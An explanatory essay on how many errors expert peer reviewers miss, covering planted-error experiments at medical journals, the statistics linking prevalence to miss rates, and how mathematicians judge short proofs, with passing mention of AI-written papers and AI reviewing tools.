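# How often expert reviewers miss errors in long arguments

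## What counts as a missed error, and how can misses be counted?

In peer review, experts judge a piece of technical work before other people rely on it. An author sends a manuscript to a journal, and an editor picks one or more researchers who know the subject to read it and advise whether to publish it, return it for changes or reject it. Funding bodies and conferences use much the same process. Most readers of a proof or a clinical trial cannot check it themselves, so they take publication as a sign that somebody competent has checked it. How reliable that sign is depends on how many errors reviewers miss, which is hard to count. The question has also become more pressing because AI systems now produce proofs and papers faster than experts can read them.

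### What reviewers certify

A reviewer usually judges both whether the work matters and whether it is right. Only the judgment about correctness bears on missed errors, and journals tend to leave its scope vague. *The present and future of peer review* points out that researchers do not agree on what peer review is for, which makes its success hard to evaluate. *The most important tasks for peer reviewers evaluating a randomized controlled trial* shows that the tasks reviewers of such trials think most important do not match the ones editors most often request.

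In mathematics, reviewers are called referees, and their job is less well defined than it looks. For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people at mathematics journals, nearly all of them editors, and collected about 100 technical referee reports. Editors said that ideally a referee would check every line, but in practice they accepted one who was convinced that the result was very probably true. Some referees certified in writing that everything was correct, while others admitted that they had not checked everything in detail. One editor said the author was 100% responsible for correctness and the referee 85%.

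A mathematics paper contains, in principle, everything a reader needs to verify it, so a referee who works through the proof is doing something close to repeating an experiment. This makes refereeing slow. Greiffenhagen's interviewees put the average at eight to ten hours, compared with two to six in other disciplines, and most editors ask for only one report because they are reluctant to take up that much of anyone else's time. Referees look for the place where the difficulty has to be overcome (one described opening a 70-page paper at page 37), check it closely, and pass over whatever seems plausible, rather than reading from start to finish.

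The reviewer of an experiment is in a different position, since the manuscript only reports work done elsewhere. *(Errors in statistical tests)3*, a commentary on misprinted statistics, observes that reviewers seldom have the data or the computer code. They would hardly have time to go through them anyway. A wrongly coded variable can invalidate a study and leave no trace in the text. Counting that as a reviewer's miss would be odd, so a fair count must include only errors that a reader of the manuscript could have found. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, applies this restriction in MathErrataBench, its test of error-finding in mathematics, which counts a defect only if the reason it is a defect is visible in the paper. Even with that restriction, some misses will be errors that the referee never looked for, so a miss rate measures what review lets through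 and is little guide to how carefully anyone read.

### Kinds of error

Errors vary widely in how much they matter, and the size of a typing mistake is no guide to the damage it can do. *(Errors in statistical tests)3* gives the example of a chi-square statistic, a number that summarises a statistical test, which was printed as 1.70 instead of 1.07. The slip was harmless because nothing else in the analysis depended on the printed figure. The same transposition in an estimate of how much a treatment raises a risk could mislead anyone who later used the estimate.

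A repairable gap is a step that the argument does not justify as written, but that can be justified. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes one in one of his own papers. The proof of Theorem 17 describes certain objects incorrectly, but the theorem still seems to hold when the description is corrected.

If a theorem is false, its proof can't be repaired. One theorem in the MathErrataBench collection gives the error of a method for solving differential equations as proportional to the fourth power of the step size, but expanding the formula gives the third power. A user who halves the step size would therefore expect the error to fall by a factor of 16, when it actually falls by a factor of 8.

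A conclusion is unsupported when it goes beyond the evidence, even if every figure is accurate. *Errata for trial publications are not uncommon, are frequently not trivial* lists a drug trial that reported an improvement at one dose as statistically significant when it was not.

A referee in the middle of a proof often cannot tell which of these kinds they are looking at. Nick Katz, who refereed Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, emailed Wiles a long series of questions. Wiles answered them easily until one, which looked like all the other requests for detail, exposed a fundamental flaw. Wiles and Richard Taylor later found a way around it, so the theorem stood, but nobody could have known that they would when Katz asked the question.

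Studies also grade severity by different rules. *K2-Horizon* grades errors by the repair they need. A minor issue has a short, routine fix that doesn't weaken any substantial claim. A moderate one needs a real argument or a limited weakening of the claim, and a serious one requires an essentially new proof or removes a large part of the result. The grade doesn't depend on whether the affected result is a main theorem. The study of trial errata grades by consequences and reserves "major" for errors that change a primary outcome and therefore the study's conclusions. This is close to the most useful general definition of a major error, which is one that undermines a main conclusion. An irreparable lemma in a side remark would be serious under *K2-Horizon*'s rule but not major under the errata study's.

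The number of misses depends a good deal on which errors are counted. Of the 38 errors in the trial errata, six were major, 20 minor and 12 trivial. A reviewer who missed all of them would have 38 misses if every error counted, but six if only major errors did.

### The rates and what they divide by

Suppose a manuscript contains ten errors and a reviewer reports eight, of which six are real. The detection rate is the share of the errors present that the reviewer reports, or 60%. (Computer scientists call this recall when the reviewer is a program.) The miss rate is the remaining 40%. The other two reports are false alarms, so precision, the share of reported errors that are real, is six out of eight, or 75%. A reviewer who objects to everything can achieve a high detection rate, but with low precision.

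Prevalence is the share of texts in a collection that contain an error of some stated severity, so it describes the texts and not the reviewer. A reviewer's miss rate can change greatly when we count texts instead of errors. Suppose a reviewer misses each major error with probability 40%, independently of the others. If a paper has three major errors, the reviewer will miss all three about 6% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

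The number of misses also depends on what counts as reporting an error. Greiffenhagen found referees who wrote that a proof had a gap but that they did not know how serious it was, or that they could not follow a step. If the step was wrong, a lenient scorer would credit them with finding the error and a strict one would not. Two studies with identical reviewers could report different miss rates because they scored such comments differently.

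### Three ways to count misses

The most direct way to count misses is to plant errors. An experimenter puts known errors into a finished paper and gives it to reviewers. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a medical journal that tested 607 of its own reviewers this way. Because the experimenter knows which errors were planted, the detection rate can be calculated as the share of them that reviewers found.

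The detection rate also depends on which errors make up the denominator. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers to test AI reviewing systems. The systems found nearly all of the first batch, so Litvak made the errors harder over several rounds, partly by deleting information whose absence a careful reader should notice. This is a sensible way to build a test, but it means that the experimenter partly chose how hard the errors were, and so partly determined the detection rate. Litvak says that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with natural ones.

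Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. When an error is natural, the author has already missed it despite reading the argument many times, and believed the argument. One of Greiffenhagen's editors remarked that mistakes have to be hidden somewhere, since the author cannot see them. No author has overlooked a planted error in this way, and the text around it was written by someone who had the correct version in mind. Errors planted by deleting text, however, may be harder to find. *K2-Horizon* adds that insertion can produce errors that would never arise in practice.

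False alarms are also hard to count when errors are planted. The original papers contain errors that nobody has listed, so when a reviewer reports something that was not planted, the experimenter cannot tell whether it is a real error. For this reason, Litvak did not try to measure precision. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used four copies of each paper, three with planted errors and one without, and counted false alarms on the copy without. This helps, although that copy can still contain the paper's original errors.

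The obvious alternative is to count real errors that come to light after review, in corrections, retractions and later versions. Most of the 717 defects in MathErrataBench, which covers 200 preprints (papers posted online before or without review), started from corrections that the papers' own authors later made. Its makers do not claim that the list is complete, and no such list could be. According to Greiffenhagen's interviewees, mistakes in mathematics usually surface when somebody, often the author, tries to use a result, so an error in a paper that nobody uses may never be found. Castillo-Ramirez adds that many errors known to specialists are never published as corrections. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI posted 722 AI-written mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 and withdrew three for errors within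 a day. Those withdrawals give only a minimum for the number of faulty manuscripts.

Errors discovered after publication also can't give a detection rate on their own. The detection rate is the number of errors caught divided by the total number caught and missed. Published corrections show some of the misses but none of the catches, because an error that a referee caught never got into print.

The third approach measures how often reviewers of the same manuscript agree, without requiring the errors to be known. Such data are plentiful because many journals routinely collect two reports. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. Among the studies that used Cohen's kappa, the average was 0.17. Kappa is 0 when reviewers agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.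 In *Structured peer review*, which covers 107 manuscripts at Elsevier journals, reviewers at least partly agreed with each other on whether the data supported the conclusions only 53% of the time.

Those low kappas are hard to interpret because the same value can correspond to very different rates of agreement. If chance alone would produce agreement on half of all manuscripts, a kappa of 0.17 corresponds to agreement on just under 59%. If nine verdicts in ten are "revise", chance alone would produce agreement on 82%, and the same kappa corresponds to 85%. *Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal* argues for other versions of the statistic and concludes from them that reviewers at one German journal agreed rather well, at least about what to accept.

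The dispute hardly matters for counting misses, because agreement between reviewers is not measured against the errors actually present. Two reviewers can agree perfectly because both overlooked the same fatal error, or look unreliable because each found a different real error, even though together they found more than either did alone. More data does not solve this. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews of Norwegian grant applications and could identify factors associated with disagreement, but not which reviewers were right. Lists of specific errors are more useful than verdicts, because the overlap between two independent lists helps estimate how many errors neither reviewer saw.

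### Why prevalence in print does not give the miss rate

The share of published papers that turn out to be wrong doesn't measure how often reviewers miss errors, because it leaves out the flawed papers they caught. If an audit finds that 6% of published papers are seriously flawed, reviewers may have missed a quarter of the flawed papers they saw, or nearly all of them.

To see why, assume that all review does is stop flawed papers. Every sound submission is then published, along with the flawed ones that reviewers miss. Suppose 200 of 1,000 submissions, or 20%, are flawed. The 800 sound ones are all published, and they make up 94% of published papers. The total published is therefore 800 ÷ 0.94, or about 851, of which 51 are flawed. Reviewers missed 51 of the 200 flawed submissions, a miss rate of 26%.

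If only 8% of submissions were flawed, there are 920 sound papers. The published total is 920 ÷ 0.94, about 979, of which 59 are flawed. Reviewers let through 59 of 80, a miss rate of 73%. In general, with p for the share of submissions that are flawed, q for the share of published papers that are flawed, and m for the miss rate,

q = pm ÷ (pm + 1 − p), and so m = q(1 − p) ÷ (p(1 − q)).

| Flawed among 1,000 submissions | Flawed papers that reach print | Miss rate |
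|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 100% |
| 80 | 59 | 73% |
| 200 | 51 | 26% |
| 500 | 32 | 6% |

In every row, 6% of the papers in the literature are flawed. Reviewers do nothing in the first row and catch almost everything in the last.

The assumption about how review works is crude, and changing it changes the answer. If authors repair the flaws that reviewers find and the repaired papers are published, the miss rate is q ÷ p, which is 30% when a fifth of submissions are flawed and 75% when 8% are. Resubmission changes the answer more. Suppose an author whose flawed paper is rejected sends it unchanged to one more journal, where reviewers are equally good. Then the 26% is the chance that at least one of the two journals would miss the flaw, and each journal's own miss rate is only about 14%.

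The audit can also be wrong. The 6% figure comes from *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by Tim Gehrunger of ETH Zurich on the mathematicians' blog Proofs and Prompts. Gehrunger and colleagues had an AI model search for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 papers on arXiv, the preprint server, and it reported major errors in about 6%. A search for counterexamples will not detect a bad proof of a true theorem. If an audit finds only half of the flawed papers, the true prevalence is 12%, and the miss rate, assuming a fifth of submissions are flawed, rises from 26% to 55%. Papers on arXiv have not necessarily been refereed, so the 6% may be closer to the rate for submissions than for published work.

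The calculation therefore requires the prevalence of errors before review, in the same field and by the same standard of severity. Somebody could work this out from submissions and referee reports, but journals keep them confidential. Greiffenhagen did not get access to any journal's archives and had to rely on what individual editors were willing to share.

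## How many planted errors do journal reviewers find?

The best-known experiments with planted errors come from medical journals. The average reviewer reported between a quarter and a third of the major errors in a deliberately bad paper, but fewer than one in five when the paper was mostly sound and the errors were subtle. People disagree about what these numbers mean, partly because a reviewer who has decided that a paper is hopeless has little reason to keep listing its faults.

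### Experiments with deliberately bad papers

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues wrote a paper about a fictitious drug trial, planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it, and sent it to the reviewers of an emergency medicine journal, who returned 203 reviews. The 15 reviewers who advised acceptance reported 17.3% of the major errors, compared with 29.6% for the 67 who advised revision and 39.1% for the 117 who advised rejection. The average across these groups, weighted by size, is about 34%. More worryingly, 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions, which they could have seen just by comparing two parts of the manuscript.

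Fiona Godlee, Catharine Gale and Christopher Martyn published a similar test in the same year, using reviewers for the BMJ, a general medical journal. They wanted to know whether reviewers do better when they don't know who the authors are, or when they have to sign their reports. They took a paper the journal had already accepted, added eight weaknesses, and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 replied. The average reviewer commented on two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names and asking for signatures made almost no difference, with group averages of 1.7 to 2.1.

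The trial of 607 BMJ reviewers is the largest of these experiments. In *Effects of training on quality of peer review*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2004) tested whether training improves reviewing, partly by counting the planted errors each reviewer found. They used three published reports of randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets which treatment. All three were about ways of organising clinical work, such as keeping medical records, so that reviewers from any branch of medicine would be familiar with the subject. The researchers removed the authors' names, changed the titles, and put nine major and five minor errors into each paper. Every reviewer was due to get the same three papers, several months apart, with three weeks to review each one. Two researchers who did not know who had written each review counted the major errors it reported, and their counts agreed closely.

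Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, according to Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability*. They did worse on the minor errors, finding an average of between 0.85 and 1.09 out of five, according to Houghton (2022) in *Keep calm and carry on*, a commentary on the weaknesses of established journals. No reviewer in any of the BMJ's experiments found every error.

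The trial's averages may overstate how many errors the journal's reviewers usually find. Only about half of the 1,256 people the researchers considered agreed to take part, and volunteers are probably keener than the rest. Those who dropped out after the first paper had found 2.11 major errors in it, compared with 2.67 for those who carried on, so the figures for the later papers come from a group that did better on the first. On the other hand, the reviewers were unpaid and knew the papers were part of a study, which may have made them less careful than usual. Knowing that somebody would mark their work may also have made them more careful. Some reviewers searched for the papers, found the published originals, realised that somebody had altered the copies they were sent, and looked harder for errors. Others who found the originals assumed the papers must be good.

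Individual reviewers also varied a great deal. Houghton gives a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of 1.9 errors around the average of 2.58. If all reviewers had been equally good, and had found or missed each error independently, the standard deviation could not have been much above 1.4. Some reviewers were therefore much better or more thorough than others, and an editor who asks only one person for a report risks getting one of the weaker reviewers.

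### When reviewers like the result

Schroter and colleagues acknowledge that the papers in these experiments were much worse than those reviewers normally see. A team led by Seth Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon at the University of Washington, used a better paper. Science News' *Journal bias* describes the experiment, which Leopold presented at a conference on peer review. The team invented a trial of antibiotics for preventing infection after joint replacement or spine surgery. In this trial, all the patients received a dose before the operation, and half of them received antibiotics for another 24 hours. The trial was well designed, but the team planted five subtle errors in the report.

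Leopold's team wrote two versions of a test manuscript comparing two treatments. In one, the data favoured one of the treatments, and in the other, neither did clearly better. Both versions had identical methods sections and the same five errors in the same places. Leopold chose a question on which surgeons disagreed, so that either answer would matter equally for patients. The team randomly divided 238 reviewers for two orthopaedic journals between the versions, and 210 returned reviews. The reviewers knew that they might receive a test manuscript during the year, but not which manuscript it was. Their behaviour is therefore better evidence about ordinary reviewing than that of the BMJ volunteers, who knew which papers were tests.

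Reviewers of the version with a positive result found an average of 0.41 of the five planted errors (8%), while reviewers of the other version found 0.85 (17%). At least 59% of the reviewers who read the positive version must have found no planted errors, because if more than 41% had found at least one, the average would have been higher than 0.41.

Reviewers also gave the methods section a higher score in the positive version, 8.24 compared with 7.53, although the section was identical in both. Publication was recommended by 97.3% of reviewers for the positive version and 80.0% for the version with no difference. The gap was much larger at one journal, where 98% recommended publishing the positive version and 71% recommended publishing the other. At the second journal the figures were 97% and 90%, a difference that could be due to chance.

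Only the results differed, so they must have changed how reviewers read the rest of the paper. Reviewers may be less suspicious when they welcome a finding, or they may look for reasons to reject a paper when they find its result dull. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, but in either case reviewers were able to find about twice as many errors as they did when they liked the result, so the detection rate depends on motivation as well as ability.

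An older Scandinavian experiment, published in 1994 by Magne Nylenna, Povl Riis and Bengt Karlsson, had a broadly similar result. They gave reviewers a paper either in English or in the reviewer's own language (Danish, Swedish or Norwegian). Riis told Science News that reviewers overwhelmingly rated the English version stronger and more often missed the statistical and other minor errors that the team had planted in it. This is harder to interpret than Leopold's result. The prestige of English may have made reviewers less critical, but reading in a second language also takes effort, and a reviewer who misses errors for that reason will think better of the paper.

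The table gives the average reviewer's detection rate in the experiments that counted errors.

| Experiment | Errors planted per paper | Reviews | Average found | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baxt, reviewers advising acceptance | 10 major | 15 | 1.7 | 17% |
| Baxt, reviewers advising revision | 10 major | 67 | 3.0 | 30% |
| Baxt, reviewers advising rejection | 10 major | 117 | 3.9 | 39% |
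| Godlee | 8 weaknesses | 221 | 2 | 25% |
| BMJ trial, first paper | 9 major | 418 to 522 | 2.58 | 29% |
| BMJ trial, second paper | 9 major | 418 to 522 | 2.71 | 30% |
| BMJ trial, third paper | 9 major | 418 to 522 | 3.0 | 33% |
| BMJ trial, minor errors | 5 minor | 418 to 522 | 0.85 to 1.09 | 17% to 22% |
| Leopold, no difference between treatments | 5 subtle | 210 across both versions | 0.85 | 17% |
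| Leopold, positive result | 5 subtle | 210 across both versions | 0.41 | 8% |

The experimenters' choice of errors could account for the whole difference between orthopaedic surgeons and emergency physicians in the table, so it isn't good evidence that the surgeons are worse reviewers. Leopold's team planted errors that they thought only a careful reader would find, while the BMJ's researchers spoiled their papers so thoroughly that they thought reviewers should reject them. I expect Leopold's figures to be the better guide for papers that a reviewer is inclined to accept, because the other papers were so unlike what a good journal usually sends out. But his figures are limited evidence, since they come from only five errors in one invented trial.

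### Which errors reviewers caught

In each of the three papers in the BMJ trial, reviewers reported biased randomisation more often than any other error. If the people running a trial can influence who gets which treatment, the groups may differ before treatment starts, and comparing them loses most of its value. Teachers of medical statistics stress this, so it is unsurprising that reviewers looked for it. Even so, only a little over 60% of the reviewers who advised rejection reported it, and fewer than 40% of the others did.

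Schroter and colleagues say that editors should not rely on reviewers to catch errors about a study's context in particular, such as whether it was worth doing given what was already known. To judge whether a study was needed, a reviewer has to bring knowledge from outside the manuscript, whereas they can check randomisation by reading one paragraph of the methods section with a standard question in mind.

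Errors that nobody planted can be just as hard to spot. The NHS summary *Effect of revealing authors conflicts of interests in peer review* cites an experiment in which 260 readers missed 95% of the 39 discrepancies in a clinical trial report, so the average reader found about two. Not all of those readers were experienced reviewers, and a discrepancy between two numbers may be harmless, so the 5% detection rate is not comparable with the rates for major errors. But the result is evidence against the idea that reviewers miss planted errors only because they are artificial.

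### Did reviewers stop once they had seen enough?

All of these rates count any error a reviewer didn't report as missed, which may be unfair to reviewers. Schroter and colleagues note that some may have stopped looking once they had found enough to reject the paper.

In a letter to Times Higher Education, Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary care at Oxford, recalls that the BMJ sent her a paper with eight planted errors without telling her it was part of an experiment. This was more likely Godlee's study than the later trial, whose participants knew they were being tested. Greenhalgh told the editors that the paper was unpublishable and probably always would be, listed three fatal flaws, and offered to write a fuller report, which they never requested. She thinks many reviewers would do the same, and "fire a quick paragraph to hole the paper below the waterline" before returning to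 their day jobs. She would have scored at most three out of eight in the experiment, although her reply gave the editors enough reason to reject the paper.

The objection is a good one, and Baxt's figures give an idea of how much it could explain. If all 117 reviewers who advised rejection had noticed all ten major errors but not written most of them down, the average detection rate would be 70% instead of 34%. That assumption is implausible, but the true rate could still be well above the reported one.

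The objection is much weaker for reviewers who did not recommend rejection. Those who recommended revision had good reason to list what needed fixing, yet they reported only 30% of the major errors. Those who recommended acceptance reported only 17%. In the BMJ trial, too, reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did.

This pattern shows that a large group of reviewers missed most of the major errors for some reason other than stopping early. It does not prove that the reviewers who advised rejection read to the end. People who notice more errors are more likely to reject a paper, so those reviewers would probably have listed more errors even if many of them had stopped early.

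A reviewer who stops early would presumably mention the worst errors, as in Greenhalgh's letter. But 68% of Baxt's reviewers, or about 138 people, did not report that the conclusions lacked support. Even if that group included everyone who did not advise rejection, it also included about 50 of the 117 who did. Some of those 50 may have seen the problem and thought that other flaws were enough, but it is an odd flaw to leave out when trying to justify rejection in one paragraph.

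Leopold's experiment is the best reply to the objection. Nearly all the reviewers who read the positive version recommended publishing it, so hardly any can have stopped because they had already decided to reject it, and they found 8% of the errors. They may have noticed some of the others and thought them too small to mention, but that would not easily explain why reviewers mentioned the same errors twice as often in the version where the treatments came out equal.

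So the objection is strongest for papers that reviewers reject and weakest for papers they want to publish, which matter more to anyone relying on published work. Stopping early can still do damage when reviewers reject a paper, because an author who receives a list of three fatal flaws may fix only those and send the paper to another journal with the other five intact.

### Verdicts and errors

In the letter, Greenhalgh also makes the broader complaint that the BMJ's staff treated reviewing as a technical job of spotting errors, when it is a matter of interpretation and judgement. If Greenhalgh is right, it makes more sense to look at the reviewers' verdicts than at the errors they listed.

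Reviewers were better at judging whether a paper should be rejected than at finding its errors. About 59% of Baxt's reviewers who gave a recommendation advised rejection. On the first paper in the BMJ trial, 70% of the reviewers who stayed in the study advised rejection, as did 58% of those who later dropped out. The trial's researchers thought all three of their papers deserved rejection, so most reviewers reached the right verdict while reporting less than a third of the major errors.

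This is less reassuring than it sounds, because reviewers had so many chances to find an error in each paper. A reviewer who has a 29% chance of catching any given major error, independently of the others, will catch at least one of nine about 95% of the time, but will catch a lone major error only 29% of the time. A single error might be easier to find because nothing else competes for the reviewer's attention, or harder because nothing else in the paper looks suspicious. Either way, a high rejection rate for a paper with nine major errors is little help in predicting what will happen to a competent paper with one.

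The BMJ trial also included no sound paper for comparison, so a reviewer who rejected every paper without reading it would have given the correct verdict each time.

### What training changed

After the first paper, Schroter and colleagues sent one group of reviewers to a full day of training, posted another group a training package to work through at home, and gave a third group no training. The training day and the package both covered what the BMJ's editors wanted from a review and how to appraise a randomised trial. Reviewers received the second paper two to three months later, and the third about six months after that.

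Of the 141 workshop participants who gave an opinion, 81% thought the training would improve their reviews, as did 82% of those who used the home package. On the second paper, the home package group found an average of 3.14 of the nine major errors and the workshop group found 2.96, compared with 2.13 for the untrained group. For people who already reviewed randomised trials, a day of instruction on finding errors in them raised the detection rate from 24% to about a third.

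Some of that gain may not be real. Schroter and colleagues suggest that people who never opened the home package may have been the ones who didn't return a second review, which would leave only the more diligent members of that group in the results. But the workshop group gained nearly as much, so this probably doesn't explain all of it.

On the third paper, the untrained group found an average of 2.71 major errors, and the trained groups found 3.37 and 3.18. These differences were no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for each reviewer's first score and for the number of comparisons. Houghton writes that training brought no significant improvement, which is true of the third paper but not of the second. The trained groups still found slightly more errors, so the benefit may have shrunk without disappearing, but it was always small. The untrained group's average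 rose by more than half an error between the second and third papers, perhaps because the third paper's errors were easier to see.

Editors who rated the reviews for overall quality saw even less change. The group with the home package scored 2.85 out of 5 on the second paper, and the untrained group scored 2.56. The researchers had decided beforehand that a difference smaller than 0.4 would not matter to an editor. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a later analysis that pooled this trial with three others, reports that training did not change the time reviewers spent, which averaged a little under two hours. It also found no effect of training on the quality of reports. Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, concludes that training may slightly improve the detection of errors.

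The effect on verdicts lasted longer. On the second paper, 92% of the group with the home package advised rejection, compared with 76% of the untrained group. On the third, the figures were 91% and 74%. Trained reviewers may have better understood how serious the flaws were, or they may just have become harsher. We can't tell which, because the trial didn't include a sound paper.

### A more favourable assessment of the BMJ

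A small study of the same journal reached a much more favorable conclusion. For *Assessment of Errors in Peer Reviews Published With Articles in The BMJ*, Arthur read the reviews, editors' letters and authors' replies that the BMJ published alongside 12 research articles in July 2021, covering 21 rounds of review by 45 reviewers. Arthur rated how well the whole process for each article had detected and dealt with errors in the study, on a scale from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4.5.

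This does not contradict the planted-error experiments, because Arthur's rating could not be a detection rate. Nobody knew how many errors the 12 manuscripts had contained, and an assessor cannot mark reviewers down for a problem that the assessor has also overlooked. All 12 articles had been good enough for the BMJ to publish. The ratings covered the combined work of editors, several reviewers and authors, often over more than one round, whereas the experiments scored one reviewer's first report. A process could therefore deserve 4.5 out of 5 for its handling of the errors that came up, even if each reviewer in it missed two thirds of the errors present.

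Arthur also rated how well the reviewers questioned the medical beliefs behind each study, such as whether the diagnosis was a sensible category and whether the treatment could work in the way proposed. The median rating was only 2. A reviewer can't find these problems, or the errors of context in the BMJ trial, by checking the methods section against a list of standard faults.

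## How well do mathematicians tell a valid proof from an invalid one?

Mathematicians do better than medical reviewers when the proofs are short, as one would expect, since a proof gives them nearly everything they need to check it. In the experiment that tested this most directly, they rejected every argument that contained a clear mistake, but they often disagreed about whether an argument without one was complete enough to count as a proof. Research papers in mathematics are much longer, and referees say they don't check every line.

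### Six short arguments

Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, showed six arguments, none longer than about a dozen lines, to 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students at Loughborough University. Participants had as long as they wanted to decide whether each argument was a valid proof. Four of the arguments were attempts to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then n is too. Inglis and Alcock told participants that students had written these four and that the other two were submissions to a popular mathematics journal.

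| Argument | Problem | Mathematicians who accepted it (of 12) | Students who accepted it (of 18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| If 3 divides n², it divides n: odd and even cases | Treats one more than a multiple of 3 as divisible by 3 | 0 | 9 |
| Same theorem, by contradiction | No clear mistake, but untidy | 7 | 11 |
| Same theorem, from n × n = 3x | Leaves out the main step | 5 | 4 |
| Same theorem, from n = 3m | Assumes the conclusion | 0 | 11 |
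| The integral of 1/x is ln x | Leaves several steps to the reader | 6 | 11 |
| Infinitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4 | Relies on one false statement | 0 | 8 |

All 12 mathematicians rejected all three arguments with clear mistakes. The students accepted these arguments 28 times out of 54, about as often as if they had guessed at random.

The mistake in the argument about primes is probably the hardest of the three to spot. The author supposes that only finitely many primes leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, multiplies them together and adds 4. The result also leaves remainder 1, and none of the listed primes divides it. The author then claims that every number leaving remainder 1 has a prime factor that does the same, which would produce a contradiction. This claim is the only error in the argument. It is false because 9 leaves remainder 1 and its only prime factor,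 3, leaves remainder 3.

The mathematicians gave the right verdict on these three arguments 36 times out of 36. That is far better than the detection rates in medicine, but the sample is small. If mathematicians missed 8% of such mistakes, they would still get all 36 right about one time in twenty. Giving the right verdict is also easier than finding the error, since a mathematician could have rejected the argument about primes for a bad reason.

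The mathematicians split on the other three arguments. If each of these was either valid or invalid, at least 16 of their 36 verdicts must have been wrong, whichever answers were right. Inglis and Alcock thought the validity of these arguments was open to dispute, so they did not score the verdicts as right or wrong.

In the argument from n × n = 3x, for example, the author writes n² as n × n, notes that this equals 3x for some whole number x, and concludes that 3 divides n. The conclusion follows because 3 is prime, and a prime that divides a product must divide one of the numbers in it. But the author never mentions this fact, which is the only hard part of the theorem. The same reasoning with 4 in place of 3 would lead to a false conclusion, since 4 divides 2 × 2 but not 2. Some readers will supply the missing fact automatically and find nothing wrong, while others will want evidence that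 the author knew it.

More surprisingly, five of the 12 mathematicians rejected the argument by contradiction. Annie and John Selden, the education researchers who used these four arguments in a 2003 study of students, called it "The Real Thing". One mathematician complained that the author had most of the ingredients of a proof but had not put them in the right order.

Weber (2008), in *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?*, watched eight mathematicians judge purported proofs, including four from the Seldens' work, and then interviewed them. All eight agreed on only two of those four. One disagreed with the rest on the third, and two did on the fourth. The Seldens had written that mathematicians agree almost uniformly about validity, but they had tested only students.

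### A calculus argument to try

The argument that split the mathematicians six to six is meant to prove that the integral of 1/x is ln x plus a constant. The usual rule for integrating powers of x breaks down for 1/x, because it would require dividing by zero, so the author uses powers close to −1 and takes a limit. Readers who remember some calculus may want to decide for themselves whether it is a proof:

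1. For every k except −1, the integral of xᵏ is xᵏ⁺¹/(k + 1) + c.
2. Changing the constant turns this into y + c′, where y = (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1).
3. Let n = 1/(k + 1). Rearranging the formula for y gives x = (1 + y/n)ⁿ.
4. By the properties of e, (1 + y/n)ⁿ tends to eʸ as n tends to infinity.
5. As n tends to infinity, k tends to −1. So x tends to eʸ, and y tends to ln x, as k tends to −1.
6. So the integral of xᵏ tends to ln x + c′ as k tends to −1, and the integral of 1/x is therefore ln x + c′.

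The theorem is true, and y tends to ln x. For example, if x is 2 and k is −0.99, y is 0.6956, while ln 2 is 0.6931. But a strict reader could object to two of the steps. Step 4 relies on a standard fact about a fixed number y, but here x is fixed and y changes as n grows.

Step 6 relies on the assumption that if the functions xᵏ approach 1/x, their integrals approach the integral of 1/x. This is not true of functions in general. For example, the area under a function that equals n between 0 and 1/n, and 0 everywhere else, is always 1. But as n grows, the function's value at any given point eventually becomes 0 and stays there, so the function it approaches has an area of 0.

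Both gaps can be filled using a textbook on analysis. Whether the argument is a proof depends on whether the author was required to fill them.

The mathematicians Inglis and Alcock quote were worried about definitions, but suspected that the gaps in the argument could be filled. One pointed out that textbooks usually define the logarithm as this integral and derive the facts about e from it, so she could not tell what the author could assume, though she added, "I bet it works". Another hesitated over the phrase about the properties of e, and thought the argument was "probably valid" but relied on a lot of hidden assumptions.

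### Missed errors and different standards

Two mathematicians may disagree about whether a proof is valid because one of them missed an error, or because they both noticed an omission but disagree about whether it is acceptable. Inglis and Alcock suggest that if one of them missed an error, the two should quickly agree once they discuss the proof.

In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one purported proof from undergraduate calculus, and found substantial disagreement. The researchers then gave those who had accepted the proof a reason that other mathematicians had raised for rejecting it. Most kept their verdict, which suggests they had not simply overlooked the problem. Some may have been defending a judgement they had already made, but I doubt that most were.

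The other results from that study are harder to interpret. Applied mathematicians were more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument. The applied mathematicians may have learned a more relaxed standard from their field, or pure mathematicians may have more practice at finding faults in this kind of argument. Those who accepted the argument were also less confident than those who rejected it. We would expect this under either explanation, since it is easier to be sure of a fault one has found than to be sure there are none.

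Mathematicians agree much more about ordinary proofs. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments qualified as proofs. The mathematicians strongly agreed that the proofs using standard methods were valid. They disagreed about one argument that relied on a picture and one that relied on a computer, both of which they considered atypical, and many recognised that their colleagues might judge these two differently. This is good evidence that mathematicians rarely reject valid ordinary proofs, but we can learn little from it about how often they catch invalid ones, because a reader who accepted every argument would also have called the standard proofs valid.

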